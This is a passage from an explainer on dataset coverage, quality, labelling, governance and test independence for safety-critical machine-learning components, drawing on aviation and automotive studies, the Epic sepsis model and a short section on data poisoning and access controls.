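The next step is dependency analysis, which distinguishes relationships required by physics from those that are only statistical. Physics can rule out a combination of conditions, while a statistical relationship, such as a tendency for rain and poor light to occur together, shows only that some combinations are rarer. If the test data must cover every possible combination, however unlikely, it must still include the rarer ones.

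The third step turns the physical relationships into constraints. Two aircraft that are far apart in height cannot collide if little time remains. The researchers treat 100 feet of vertical separation as a near collision, and the aircraft carrying the system can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute, or 53.3 feet a second. With τ seconds left until the aircraft are closest, the largest height difference that can still matter is

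h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

At ten seconds the limit is about 633 feet, so the method drops cells with larger differences. At about 26 seconds or more, it keeps the full range of 1,500 feet. Another constraint removes every cell in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The fourth step is binning. The bins should be narrower where a parameter matters more for safety, but the researchers made them equally wide for this demonstration.

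| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells (product)** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

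The last step is to count the cells that contain data. The 1.97 million rows occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. The constraints removed 60.2% of the cells, leaving 76,416 required cells. The data occupied 2,001 of these, or 2.62%, and left 74,415 empty. Coverage fell because the constraints removed a larger share of the occupied cells than of all cells.

The simulations were not designed to fill cells, so the low figure does not measure the network's quality. Stefani and colleagues see the list of empty cells as the useful result, because engineers can use it to design new simulations until no cells are empty. They did not run those simulations, so the study shows how to find the gaps but not how much work it would take to close them.

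Before the 60% reduction, the researchers cut the number of cells by 99.7% by giving two parameters a single bin each. They dropped the previous advisory because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft, and they dropped the other aircraft's vertical rate because that aircraft always flew level in their simulations. But the ODD that Werner and colleagues wrote for the same kind of system lets the other aircraft climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute. Restoring the vertical rate's 32 bins would give 6,144,000 cells before the constraints are applied, and coverage would drop from 3.36% to about 0.1%.

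Stefani and colleagues say that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This holds for the height limit as long as the other aircraft flies level, but it is doubtful for the cells in which the aircraft are moving apart. For example, the method drops the cell in which the pilot's aircraft is 300 feet below the other one and slowly descending, 30 seconds before they are closest. If the network wrongly advised a climb there, an average of 600 feet a minute would bring the two aircraft level in time to collide, so a test should look for this error.

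A coverage percentage depends on the chosen ranges, bins and excluded cells, so it means little without a list of them. DLR's 2026 papers variously give the range of height differences as ±1,500, ±2,800 and ±10,000 feet. The explanation given for some of the variation is that the numbers only illustrate a process. Wider bins also raise coverage, and with one bin per parameter a single example covers everything.

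### Checking frequencies before combinations

A dataset can include every combination of operating conditions but in the wrong proportions. Representativeness is the degree to which frequencies in the data match those in operation. In an August 2026 follow-up, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues argue that engineers should check representativeness before completeness. They reason that correcting the proportions means adding data, which changes the mix of combinations and invalidates any earlier completeness check.

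This argument is weak, because adding data doesn't remove examples from any cell, so a dataset that had passed the completeness check would still pass. The more likely problem is that adding examples to thousands of rare cells makes rare conditions too common. The proposed procedure can catch this because it loops back and checks the proportions again. But one dataset can pass both checks only if it is large enough to hold an example of the rarest required cell in its true proportion. If that condition makes up one frame in ten million, the dataset needs about ten million frames.

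The follow-up gives more useful guidance on comparing frequencies. Engineers first need a target distribution for each parameter, preferably from real operations, otherwise from simulation, physical reasoning or expert judgement. The chi-squared test is a common way to compare data with a target, but on very large datasets it rejects data for differences too small to matter. Suppose half of all encounters should be at night and 50.1% of those in the data are. With 10,000 examples the test statistic is 0.04, far below the usual rejection limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million examples it is 7.9, so the test rejects the data.

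Stefani and colleagues therefore measure the size of the mismatch. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums P × ln(P/Q) over all bins, where P is a bin's share in the target and Q its share in the data. If half of the encounters should be at night but only 10% of those in the data are, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51

The researchers treat anything below 0.15 as good and 0.5 or more as a failure. These limits are their own, not EASA's.

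In the vertical system's data, the time to closest approach filled every bin and closely matched its target distribution, with a divergence of 0.0002. The height difference filled 89.65% of its bins but had a divergence of 1.04, because most rows lay within 500 feet while the target distribution was much wider. That target was an assumption, and the researchers concede that real encounters also concentrate at small height differences, so the mismatch may be partly due to the target rather than the data.

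The paper also checks the data with Cramér's V, which it defines as the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of examples. By this measure the height data is "good", at 0.17, although it fails on divergence. The disagreement may be an artefact of how V was calculated. When two distributions are close, V squared should be roughly twice the divergence. For the distance between aircraft in the horizontal system, a divergence of 0.0236 implies a V of about 0.22, but the published value is 0.0212. The paper's discussion mentions a further division by the degrees of freedom, which is missing from its formula and would explain the tenfold difference. Under the formula as printed, the height data would fail on both measures.

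Both measures apply to one parameter at a time. If half of driving should be at night and half in rain, a dataset split evenly between dry nights and rainy days would match both targets but contain no rainy nights. Only a check on combinations of parameters, such as the pairwise check EASA anticipates in its guidance, can find that gap.

### What full coverage leaves open

A cell counts as covered once it holds one example, even if the detector failed on that example, so the carmaker could fill every cell and still have a faulty detector. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient. They refer to an older model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Filling a cell meets only the first condition. They propose combining coverage with tests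 of behaviour, for instance by planting faults on purpose and checking whether the tests in each cell expose them. Engineers can also require more than one example per cell, though how many is a question about data quality.

The objection is more serious for cameras. In VerticalCAS, the parameters that define the cells are also the numbers that the network receives. A cell that is 30 feet high, 200 feet a minute wide and one second long contains nearly identical inputs, at least while the other aircraft flies level. For a pedestrian detector, the cell "light rain, dusk, 20 to 25 metres away" contains images that vary widely in clothing, posture and background. Engineers may therefore learn much less about a pedestrian detector from a method that works for VerticalCAS.

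Categorical parameters raise a different problem. The method handles continuous or ordered parameters, and it can convert some others, for example by replacing "time of day" with a level of illumination. Stefani and colleagues exclude purely categorical parameters and say that these need separate treatment. One option is to give each category its own bin and count as before, and an earlier project by EASA and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, did something similar with mission patterns and operating environments. But tests on pedestrians and cyclists provide almost no evidence about people in wheelchairs, unlike tests at 20 and 22 metres, which provide some evidence about 21 metres. The list of categories can also keep growing, as it does when new kinds of scooter appear.

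Conditions that nobody listed are the hardest case, because they never enter the ratio. Werner and colleagues assume that anything missing from the table does not affect the system, and add that engineers must validate this assumption. Kaakai and colleagues show how it can fail. Their takeoff ODD includes only altitude and Mach number, not air temperature. On a warm day, the model can receive values well inside its ODD, such as Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, and give the response that suits Mach 0.225. Monitoring in operation may not detect this, because engineers who knew which feature to monitor would already have included it in the ODD.

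Several measures reduce the risk from conditions missing from the list, but none can prove that the list is complete. Werner and colleagues suggest dividing the environment into layers and searching each one, consulting standards and existing datasets, and tracing a signal's path to the sensor to see what could disturb it. For the invented car, that path runs through spray, windscreen and lens. Kaakai and colleagues add analysis of data from service and limits on the output, which catch a wrong response if it is extreme enough.

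Finding a missing parameter also lowers the coverage figure. One new parameter with two values doubles the number of cells, so a dataset that had filled all of them may now fill only half. A team judged on that figure has a reason to stop looking for missing parameters.

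## What makes a dataset good enough

One example is enough to cover a cell of the operational design domain (ODD), but it cannot show how often the detector fails there. It may also be mislabeled, or come from a street that also appears in the training data. Engineers therefore set requirements for a dataset besides coverage, and some of these requirements conflict.

### Six properties and their measures

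ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, lists nine dataset properties, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives as accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a research project on approving learned components in aviation, discusses two more, balance and relevance, which come from a draft ISO/IEC standard on data quality. The six properties below have the most direct effect on what a network learns and what its tests can show.

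| Property | Meaning | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The data contain examples of every relevant condition in the ODD. | Share of required cells that hold enough examples |
| Representativeness | Frequencies in the data match those in operation. | Divergence between the two sets of frequencies |
| Label accuracy | Each label gives the output that a correct component would give. | Share of wrong labels in a random sample that experts recheck |
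| Balance | Conditions or classes appear in similar amounts. | Entropy of their shares |
| Relevance | The features and records help with the task. | Relevant features (or records) divided by all of them |
| Independence | The test data do not leak information from the training data. | Overlap in places, times and people between the two sets |

In data management, "completeness" can also mean the share of records with no missing values. The EASA deliverable cites the formula C = 1 − T/N, where N is the number of records and T is the number with at least one missing value. A million daytime frames with every field filled in would score 1, even if the detector also had to work at night. Engineers can avoid this problem in a conventional database because they can list what belongs in it. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) gives the example of all runways and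 taxiways at every airport in France. Because it is impossible to list every possible camera image, engineers have to replace strict completeness with a statistical criterion for image datasets.

The draft standard measures balance poorly. It finds the sample farthest from the dataset's average, for example in brightness, and divides the average by that distance. Suppose daytime frames have a brightness of about 160 and night frames about 40. A dataset split evenly between them averages 100 and scores 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7. A dataset of only daytime frames, ranging from 150 to 170 and averaging 160, scores 160 ÷ 10, or 16. If a higher score means better balance, as the formula suggests, the carmaker could improve its score by deleting the night frames. Entropy, the sum of −p × ln p over the share p of each condition, doesn't have this fault. It is 0.69 for the even split and 0 for the daytime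 set.

Label accuracy is expensive to check, so teams often measure whether annotators agree. Raw agreement can mislead when most frames are empty. If two annotators each mark a pedestrian in 5% of frames and give the same answer on 94%, that sounds good, but marking frames at random at the same rate would give 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

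A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In this example, when one annotator marks a pedestrian, the other agrees only two times in five. A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, because both annotators may be following the same bad instruction about people on scooters.

Relevance depends on expert judgement, because someone has to decide which features matter before anyone can count them. Deleting a feature that looks irrelevant can also make the dataset less complete. The takeoff model that ignored air temperature is an example of how much one missing feature can matter.

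### Rare cases and true proportions

Adding rare cases makes a dataset more complete but less representative. In the invented example, wheelchair users make up 1 in 100,000 encounters. Suppose the detector misses one in 50 of them and one in 50,000 other pedestrians. A test set of a million encounters sampled in true proportion would contain about ten wheelchair users, and the detector would have an 82% chance of missing none of them.

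The carmaker then adds 990 encounters with wheelchair users. It can now expect about 20 misses in the 1,000 encounters, which makes the weakness obvious. But wheelchair users are now a hundred times as common in the test set as they should be, so the measured overall miss rate has doubled from about 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 25,000, although the detector is the same.

In the executive summary of the aviation project *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues call this trade-off necessary because a network cannot model rare cases correctly unless developers amplify them. The EASA deliverable also reports finding no published way to balance every influential factor while keeping the data representative.

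For test data, the conflict is less serious than this suggests. The carmaker can measure each group separately and weight the results by the group's share in operation:

0.00001 × 1/50 + 0.99999 × 1/50,000 ≈ 1/49,500

This recovers the true overall rate if the carmaker knows the real shares. Training data are harder to correct, because adding wheelchair users also changes how readily the network reports one, which may increase false detections.

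A requirement for a "representative" dataset can mean different things. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls a dataset adequately representative if it covers the inputs and contains more examples where the risk is higher, so that the network makes fewer errors there. Such a dataset would not meet EASA's definition, which requires a distribution similar to the real one.

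### How many examples a rare condition needs

To estimate a miss rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, engineers need roughly this many independent examples:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Estimating a 1% miss rate to within one percentage point takes about 380 independent examples. A condition seen in one frame per million gives only 100 examples in 100 million frames. Even if all 100 were independent, the margin would be about two percentage points, twice the miss rate.

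The 100 examples are unlikely to be independent, because a four-second encounter fills 120 frames and all 100 could show the same person. If the carmaker counts encounters instead of frames, it needs 380 × 120 = 45,600 frames of the condition, and therefore 45.6 billion frames in total. The hypothetical fleet would take 42 days to record them.

The formula also understates the uncertainty for rates this low. A 1% miss rate means about four misses in 380 encounters, and the exact 95% interval for four misses runs from 0.3% to 2.7%.

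The detector's limit of 1 missed encounter in 20,000 is much tighter than 1%. The carmaker would need about 60,000 encounters with this rare condition, and no misses, to show with 95% confidence by testing alone that the detector meets the limit there. The fleet would take 18 years to record that many. The carmaker could collect them sooner with a bigger fleet or by staging encounters on a test track. Otherwise it has to rely partly on simulation, or on evidence other than a count of misses.

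### Deriving a dataset requirement

Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describe the dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 as a V, the shape that engineers use to pair each stage of design with a later check. It has six phases:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers map each safety requirement on the learned component, and each part of the ODD, to requirements on the data.
2. **Design.** They choose the sources, the labels and the supporting information to store, such as weather and location.
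3. **Implementation.** The team collects or generates the data and labels them.
4. **Verification.** Reviewers check that the dataset meets its written requirements.
5. **Validation.** They check that it serves its intended use.
6. **Maintenance.** The team updates it as conditions change.

Safety analysis accompanies the first three phases and can add requirements. A hazard and operability study, for example, applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the dataset. For pedestrians at night, "no" means the dataset lacks that condition, and "wrong" means the data is labelled incorrectly.

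The invented carmaker could use this process to fill in the "stated number" that its data requirement left open. Suppose it decides to measure the detector's miss rate for wheelchair users on unlit roads to within one percentage point, expecting a rate of about 1%, and to support the stricter limit with other evidence. Its test data would then need:

- at least 380 separate encounters of this kind (completeness);
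- at most one wrong label in 1,000, so that labelling errors don't swamp a 1% miss rate (accuracy);
- no street or person that also appears in the training data (independence);
- a recorded estimate of how often such encounters happen, so that the results can carry the right weight (representativeness).

Abbaspour and colleagues' own examples are less convincing. One requires at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data, and another requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, for training and validation. The checks work as intended. For example, a set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 are annotated. But Abbaspour and colleagues don't derive either number from a safety requirement. They say reviewers should confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate, but they don't show the calculation.

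The third example concerns pedestrians partly hidden behind other objects. Each pedestrian in the dataset must be no more than 70% hidden, but a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would meet this requirement. For the network to learn about partly hidden people, the requirement must also set a minimum number of them, such as 380 encounters in which the person is 50% to 70% hidden.

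*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves others to break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the learned component, and assumes they have already done so. According to the paper, this has not happened for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but can ask the driver to take over.

Abbaspour and colleagues also reviewed how well the publications for three widely used driving datasets (KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open) document the nine properties. All three give explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. They give only partial evidence of label accuracy, completeness and representativeness, because they don't report audited label error rates or coverage targets. KITTI gives partial evidence of independence, and the other two give none. The review covered only documentation,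 so the data may be better than these findings suggest. Still, these datasets were made for comparing research methods, and a carmaker that used one as safety evidence would have to do the missing checks itself.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA sets objectives for the data, but Werner and colleagues note that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on the tools and methods for meeting them. The Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project looked for such methods and also studied generalisation and robustness. EASA (2024) describes it as a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The opinions in the report are the consortium's, not the regulator's, though EASA used the project's early findings in its draft guidance.

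It had three use cases:

- **Speech recognition** for air traffic control, with a target of at most 10% wrong words whatever the speaker's accent or the background noise.
- **Visual inspection** of aircraft for dents and lightning damage, with a target of 95% accuracy.
- **Collision avoidance** for drones, using a system called ACAS Xu, where a network has to reproduce a large table of precomputed advice.

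The researchers drew on more than 80 references to choose methods they could try. They tested these first on small datasets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on the use cases. Principal component analysis reduces many features to the few combinations that vary the most, so analysts can plot the records and look for gaps. Entropy measures how evenly the records are spread. Neuron coverage shows which parts of a trained network the data activate. The team also tried graph-based analysis, off-the-shelf tools, a method that characterises the feature space, and a risk-based approach that compares groups. For the speech data, the risk-based approach included counting samples and speaking time by gender, separately for pilots and controllers.

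None of these methods clearly measured completeness or representativeness. Galibert and colleagues had identified more than fifteen factors that influence them, including the number of dimensions in the data and how people label it. No method they tested could isolate even a subset of these factors, mainly because most had been designed for other purposes. All the methods needed rigorous expert analysis. They worked on tables and images, but the experiments on speech gave no helpful results.

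Better tools probably won't remove the need for experts. Galibert and colleagues point out that an objective estimate of either property requires knowing the full extent and true distribution of what the data should show. Engineers can at least write down the ranges of the inputs for ACAS Xu, but for dents on aircraft, somebody has to estimate how often each kind occurs, and inspection records contain only the dents that inspectors found.

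These properties are also confused in the literature. For example, one study reviewed in the EASA deliverable treats evenly spread records as a sign of representativeness. Real conditions are rarely even, so an even spread is closer to balance.

### Snow on stop signs and fog on railway tracks

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, show how a dataset with good coverage can hide a weakness. They looked for conditions missing from two test sets, added them artificially and measured the effect.

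Their first network recognises stop signs in a German collection of traffic-sign images. It missed 3.33% of stop signs in the original images. The test conditions did not include snow, and when the researchers added artificial snow, the network missed 32.6%.

The other network marks railway tracks and surrounding objects in images taken from trains and trams. The researchers scored it by mean intersection over union, which is the area that both the network and the labels assign to a class, divided by the area that either assigns to it, averaged over the classes. The test images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. They included sun, rain and cloud but no fog, which was not on the list of labels. Adding artificial fog to every image lowered the score from 57.68% to 43.87%.

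These results show that conditions missing from the test sets affect the networks' performance. The networks may do better or worse in real snow or fog than in the artificial kind. Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic test data can replace collected data.

How they choose test data makes this question more pressing. They treat a drop in performance as a sign that new images are useful, but unrealistic images also lower performance. In one experiment they altered images to trigger combinations of neuron activity that the test set lacked, and the network missed 98.33% of the stop signs. If a camera on the road could never capture such images, the failures would be weak evidence about safety. They do say that engineers should check whether artificially created inputs can occur in the ODD.

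### Synthetic data as a remedy

Synthetic data can supply situations that are too rare or too dangerous to record. A simulator can place a wheelchair user on an unlit road in heavy rain 10,000 times and label every frame without human error. Such data can be good enough to train on. In *Driving in the Matrix* (2017), Johnson-Roberson and colleagues trained a car detector only on video game images. On real images from KITTI, it beat the same kind of detector trained on real street scenes from another dataset, although it needed many more training images.

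That experiment concerned ordinary cars, and there were plenty of real images to test on. For rare conditions, it is hard to check whether the simulation is right. Suppose the detector misses 1% of 100,000 simulated encounters. The margin of error is about 0.06 percentage points. But if the carmaker has only 100 real encounters of the same kind, it knows the real miss rate only to within about two points, so it could easily fail to notice that the simulator makes the task too easy. Recreating each real encounter in the simulator and comparing the two outcomes would reveal more than comparing the averages, but it would still depend on those 100 encounters.

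The EASA deliverable warns that synthetic data will never match the complexity of real life. It also describes generators that imitate the distribution of an existing dataset, which therefore inherit that dataset's gaps. For example, a generator trained on data from a fleet in a warm country has no basis for producing realistic snow.

Abbaspour and colleagues are too confident in simulated test data. They suggest adding simulated scenes with dangerous shadows to the test data as objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements in extreme conditions. A failure in these scenes is a good reason to investigate, but a success is weaker evidence until somebody has compared the simulated shadows with real ones.

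### Errors in test labels

Wrong labels in a test set can distort the measured miss rate in either direction. For example, a detector might miss 1% of real pedestrians. If 3% of the encounters labeled as having a pedestrian actually have none, and the detector correctly reports none, the test counts those encounters as misses and the measured miss rate is about 4%.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If annotators overlook 2% of pedestrians, perhaps people in dark clothes at night, and the detector misses all of them too, a measured miss rate of 1% means a true rate of about 3%, because the test counts only labeled pedestrians.

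Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used research datasets. They used an algorithm to find labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, then asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The errors could also change which model looked best. On the corrected ImageNet labels, a small network would outperform a larger one if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%.

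Later work found that labelling errors matter more as models improve. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan et al., 2022) examined the remaining mistakes of some of the best ImageNet models and found that nearly half were not mistakes. A detector with a limit of 1 in 20,000 has the same problem, since even one wrong label in 1,000 is 20 times that limit. The carmaker therefore has to recheck every apparent miss by hand, which is feasible because there should be few of them. It also has to look for people whom the annotators overlooked, who are much harder to find. Software such as Cleanlab, which grew out of Northcutt's work and which MLEAP tried on its aircraft images, can flag suspicious labels, but it may not flag a person whom both the annotators and the model failed to see.

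### The Epic sepsis model

A large dataset can come from the wrong population. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a learned model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients with sepsis do better when treatment starts early. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

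*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

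The researchers also measured how often the model gave a higher score to a stay with sepsis than to one without. It did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. The study included too many stays for chance to explain a gap of this size.

It is less clear how much of the gap came from the population, because the Michigan study differed from the development data in both its patients and its definition of sepsis. Epic's labels depended partly on when clinicians had recognised the disease, whereas Wong and colleagues applied published criteria. A hospital that checked only whether its patients resembled Epic's would have missed the difference in definitions.

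Epic disputed the findings, saying the study had left out the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. In October 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that the company had changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins. Epic had also begun recommending that the model be trained on each hospital's own patients before clinical use.

Training on local patients corrects for the wrong population, but it may not correct for labels and inputs that reflect what doctors have already done. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the original model again at Michigan. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture, the model did about as well as guessing. Much of its apparent skill may therefore have come from detecting that a doctor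 was already worried. A hospital could reproduce that fault by training a model on its own records, even if those records were complete and representative.

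## Controlling data that keep growing and changing

The invented carmaker's dataset changes every day, so the company can lose track of exactly which frames trained the detector in its customers' cars. Data governance is the set of rules, roles and records that control how people collect, label, change, use and delete data. Good governance doesn't guarantee good data. The carmaker could keep perfect records of a dataset with no wheelchair users in it. It could also have an excellent dataset but be unable to show an assessor where the data came from.

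*From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) treats data as trustworthy only to the extent that checkable evidence supports their use for a particular task, in a given context and at a given time. By this definition, data can become less trustworthy even if no pixel changes, for example if the carmaker loses the record of which camera took the pictures.

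### One recording from capture to deletion

A driver in the hypothetical fleet brakes hard for a woman with an umbrella on a wet evening. The car saves 20 seconds of video, or 600 frames.

| Step | What happens to the recording | Records an assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera records 600 frames. | Car, time and place; camera model, settings and software version |
| Upload | The car sends the clip because the driver braked hard. | The owner's consent or another legal basis; the upload rule and how often it selects such clips |
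| Selection | An engineer picks 40 frames for labelling. | The reason for the choice and the engineer's name |
| Labelling | An annotator at another company draws the boxes. | Version of the label instructions, annotator's ID, later corrections |
| Storage | The frames join release 12 of the dataset. | A fingerprint of each file; who may change it |
| Training | Version 4.1 of the detector trains on release 12. | Training settings; which frames served for training and which for testing; who approved the release |
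| Deletion | The woman asks the carmaker to delete the video. | Date, reason, person responsible, and every copy and release affected |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing one pixel changes the hash. A common type is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for a million frames take up only 32 megabytes. If the carmaker stores a list of hashes for each release, including those of the label files, it can state exactly what release 12 contained without copying all the video again.

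These records are most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose tests two years later show that the detector often misses people with umbrellas. The engineers find that version 3 of the label instructions didn't mention umbrellas, and that some annotators skipped anyone whose head was hidden. They can find every frame labelled under version 3, relabel those frames, and list the detectors trained on them. Without the version number, they would have to recheck the whole dataset. This traceability connects a network to its data, but it doesn't explain why the network failed on a particular frame.

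Regulators ask for much of this. *Annex IV* to the EU's AI Act says that the technical documentation for high-risk systems must describe the provenance of the training data, how the developer obtained and selected them, and the labelling and cleaning methods. It must also include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets.

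### Recordings chosen by triggers

The hypothetical fleet records far more video than the cars could send over a mobile network, so each car uses rules, called triggers, to choose which clips to upload. A trigger might respond to hard braking, to an object that the radar detects and the camera doesn't, or to the detector's uncertainty. In *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), an interview study in the Swedish car industry, one developer said that uncertainty estimates help the team decide which data to select.

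Triggers are good at finding difficult cases, but they make the uploaded clips a biased sample. If the carmaker knows the probability πᵢ that the car would upload encounter i, it can correct for this by giving the encounter a weight of 1/πᵢ:

estimated miss rate = Σ(mᵢ/πᵢ) ÷ Σ(1/πᵢ)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the detector missed the pedestrian and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the cars meet 101,000 pedestrians in a week. They upload all 1,000 encounters in which the driver braked hard, and a random 1% of the other 100,000, which makes another 1,000. Reviewers find 50 misses in the hard-braking clips and 2 in the random ones. The unweighted miss rate is 52 in 2,000, or 2.6%. The weighted rate is

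(50 × 1 + 2 × 100) ÷ (1,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 100) = 250 ÷ 101,000 ≈ 0.25%

so the raw figure was ten times too high. The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, because most of it comes from two misses that count a hundred times each. Allowing for chance in that count of two, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.8%.

Weighting cannot correct for encounters that the cars had no chance of uploading. If a pedestrian steps into the road and back onto the kerb, and the driver misses them and the system fails to detect them, the driver doesn't brake and the detector reports no uncertainty, so nothing triggers an upload. Gopinath and colleagues cite several studies in which neural classifiers stayed confident on unfamiliar inputs, so a trigger that relies on uncertainty will miss some of the worst errors. The carmaker therefore also needs a random sample of all driving,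 which at 1% is only 36 seconds of video per car per day.

The probabilities also have to be right. Some owners refuse consent, some cars have full storage, and others never connect to Wi-Fi. If owners in one district refuse more often than others, that district will appear less often in the data than the trigger settings imply. A software update can also change a trigger, so the upload record needs to include the rule in force at the time.

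### Automatic labels and how to audit them

A person takes a minute to label a frame, so people cannot label everything that arrives. Developers often have a larger network draw the boxes instead. This network doesn't have to run in real time, and it can use later frames in which a pedestrian is closer. Heyn and colleagues note that automatic annotation still regularly fails to replace human annotators.

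A more serious problem for safety evidence is that the labelling network may fail on the same cases as the detector, especially if both trained on the same recordings. Suppose each of them misses 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are unrelated, the test still gives a miss rate of about 1%, because the labels include nearly everyone the detector missed. If they miss the same people, the measured rate is zero. Retraining the detector on those labels would also teach it to treat the people both networks missed as background.

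Comparing the two networks cannot reveal objects that both miss, because their outputs agree. A person has to look at some frames without seeing the machine's boxes, or another sensor has to provide the evidence. For example, the carmaker could fit a few test cars with laser scanners.

Human checking doesn't have to grow with the dataset. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no error in n randomly chosen labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 2,995, this is about 5%. So if reviewers check about 3,000 random labels and find no error, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. The sample size is the same for a million labels as for a billion, and checking it takes 50 hours at a minute per label.

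Finding one error raises the number of labels needed for the same claim to about 4,750. The carmaker should fix the sample size in advance, because a team that throws away failed audits and draws again will eventually pass. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the team has a better than even chance of a clean audit within 14 attempts. The carmaker also has to draw the labels at random from the whole dataset, because checking 100 labels from each of 30 journeys mostly gives information about those journeys.

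Reviewers also miss wrong labels. If they notice only 80% of them, an audit of 3,000 labels that finds no errors supports an error rate below 0.125%, not 0.1%. Reviewers who check only existing boxes will never find a pedestrian without one, so they need to sample whole frames and search them for people.

An overall audit provides almost no information about small groups. If wheelchair users make up 1 in 100,000 labelled people, a sample of 3,000 contains 0.03 of them on average, so the audit would probably be clean even if every one of their labels were wrong. Each group needs its own audit, and auditing 20 groups would mean checking 60,000 labels, which would take 1,000 hours. Very rare cases are easier to check in full. For example, the fleet meets a wheelchair user on an unlit road in heavy rain only about 330 times a year. Each new batch of labels also needs an audit.

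### Near-copies in the test set

The AI Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market (the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This independence is easy to lose with video. If the carmaker assigns 80% of frames to training at random, a test frame from the middle of a clip has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one adjacent frame in the training set. The detector can then do well on the test because it has memorized a coat that appears in both sets.

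Splitting by journey removes these near-copies, but a commuter may drive down the same street every morning, past the same parked cars and the same person at the bus stop. Splitting by place is safer. The carmaker could divide the map into squares, compute a number from each square's ID, and assign squares whose number ends in 0 to 7 to training, 8 to validation and 9 to testing. Later recordings from a square would go into the same set, so training and test streets would stay separate as the dataset grew. However, a rare condition can end up entirely in one set. If the only street with trams is in a training square, the test set will have no trams.

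Test data can also leak through other networks. The labelling network may have trained on recordings that are now in the test set, or the new detector may have started from the weights of an older detector that trained on them. An assessor therefore needs the data history of every network that contributed to the detector. Engineers can also cause a leak if they study each failure on the test set and then collect similar clips for training. They are then using the test set for tuning, which the Act defines as the purpose of validation data.

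### Tampering

Someone with access to the data can alter them so that the network learns a fault, an attack known as poisoning. Suppose a bribed annotator removes the boxes around people wearing a certain logo in 100 frames out of a million. A random audit of 3,000 frames has only a 26% chance of including any of them. Random mistakes at this rate of 0.01% might do little harm, but these all push the detector towards missing people who wear the logo.

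Access controls are a better defence than sampling. Each car can sign a clip's fingerprint when it records the clip, so that later changes to the video are detectable. The carmaker can keep every old version of a label, log each change, and require a second person to approve it. These controls still don't show that the data were right to begin with, because blurred images from a camera with a dirty lens would have valid signatures. Gopinath and colleagues make the same point about provenance, which shows where data came from and what happened to them but not whether the values are correct.

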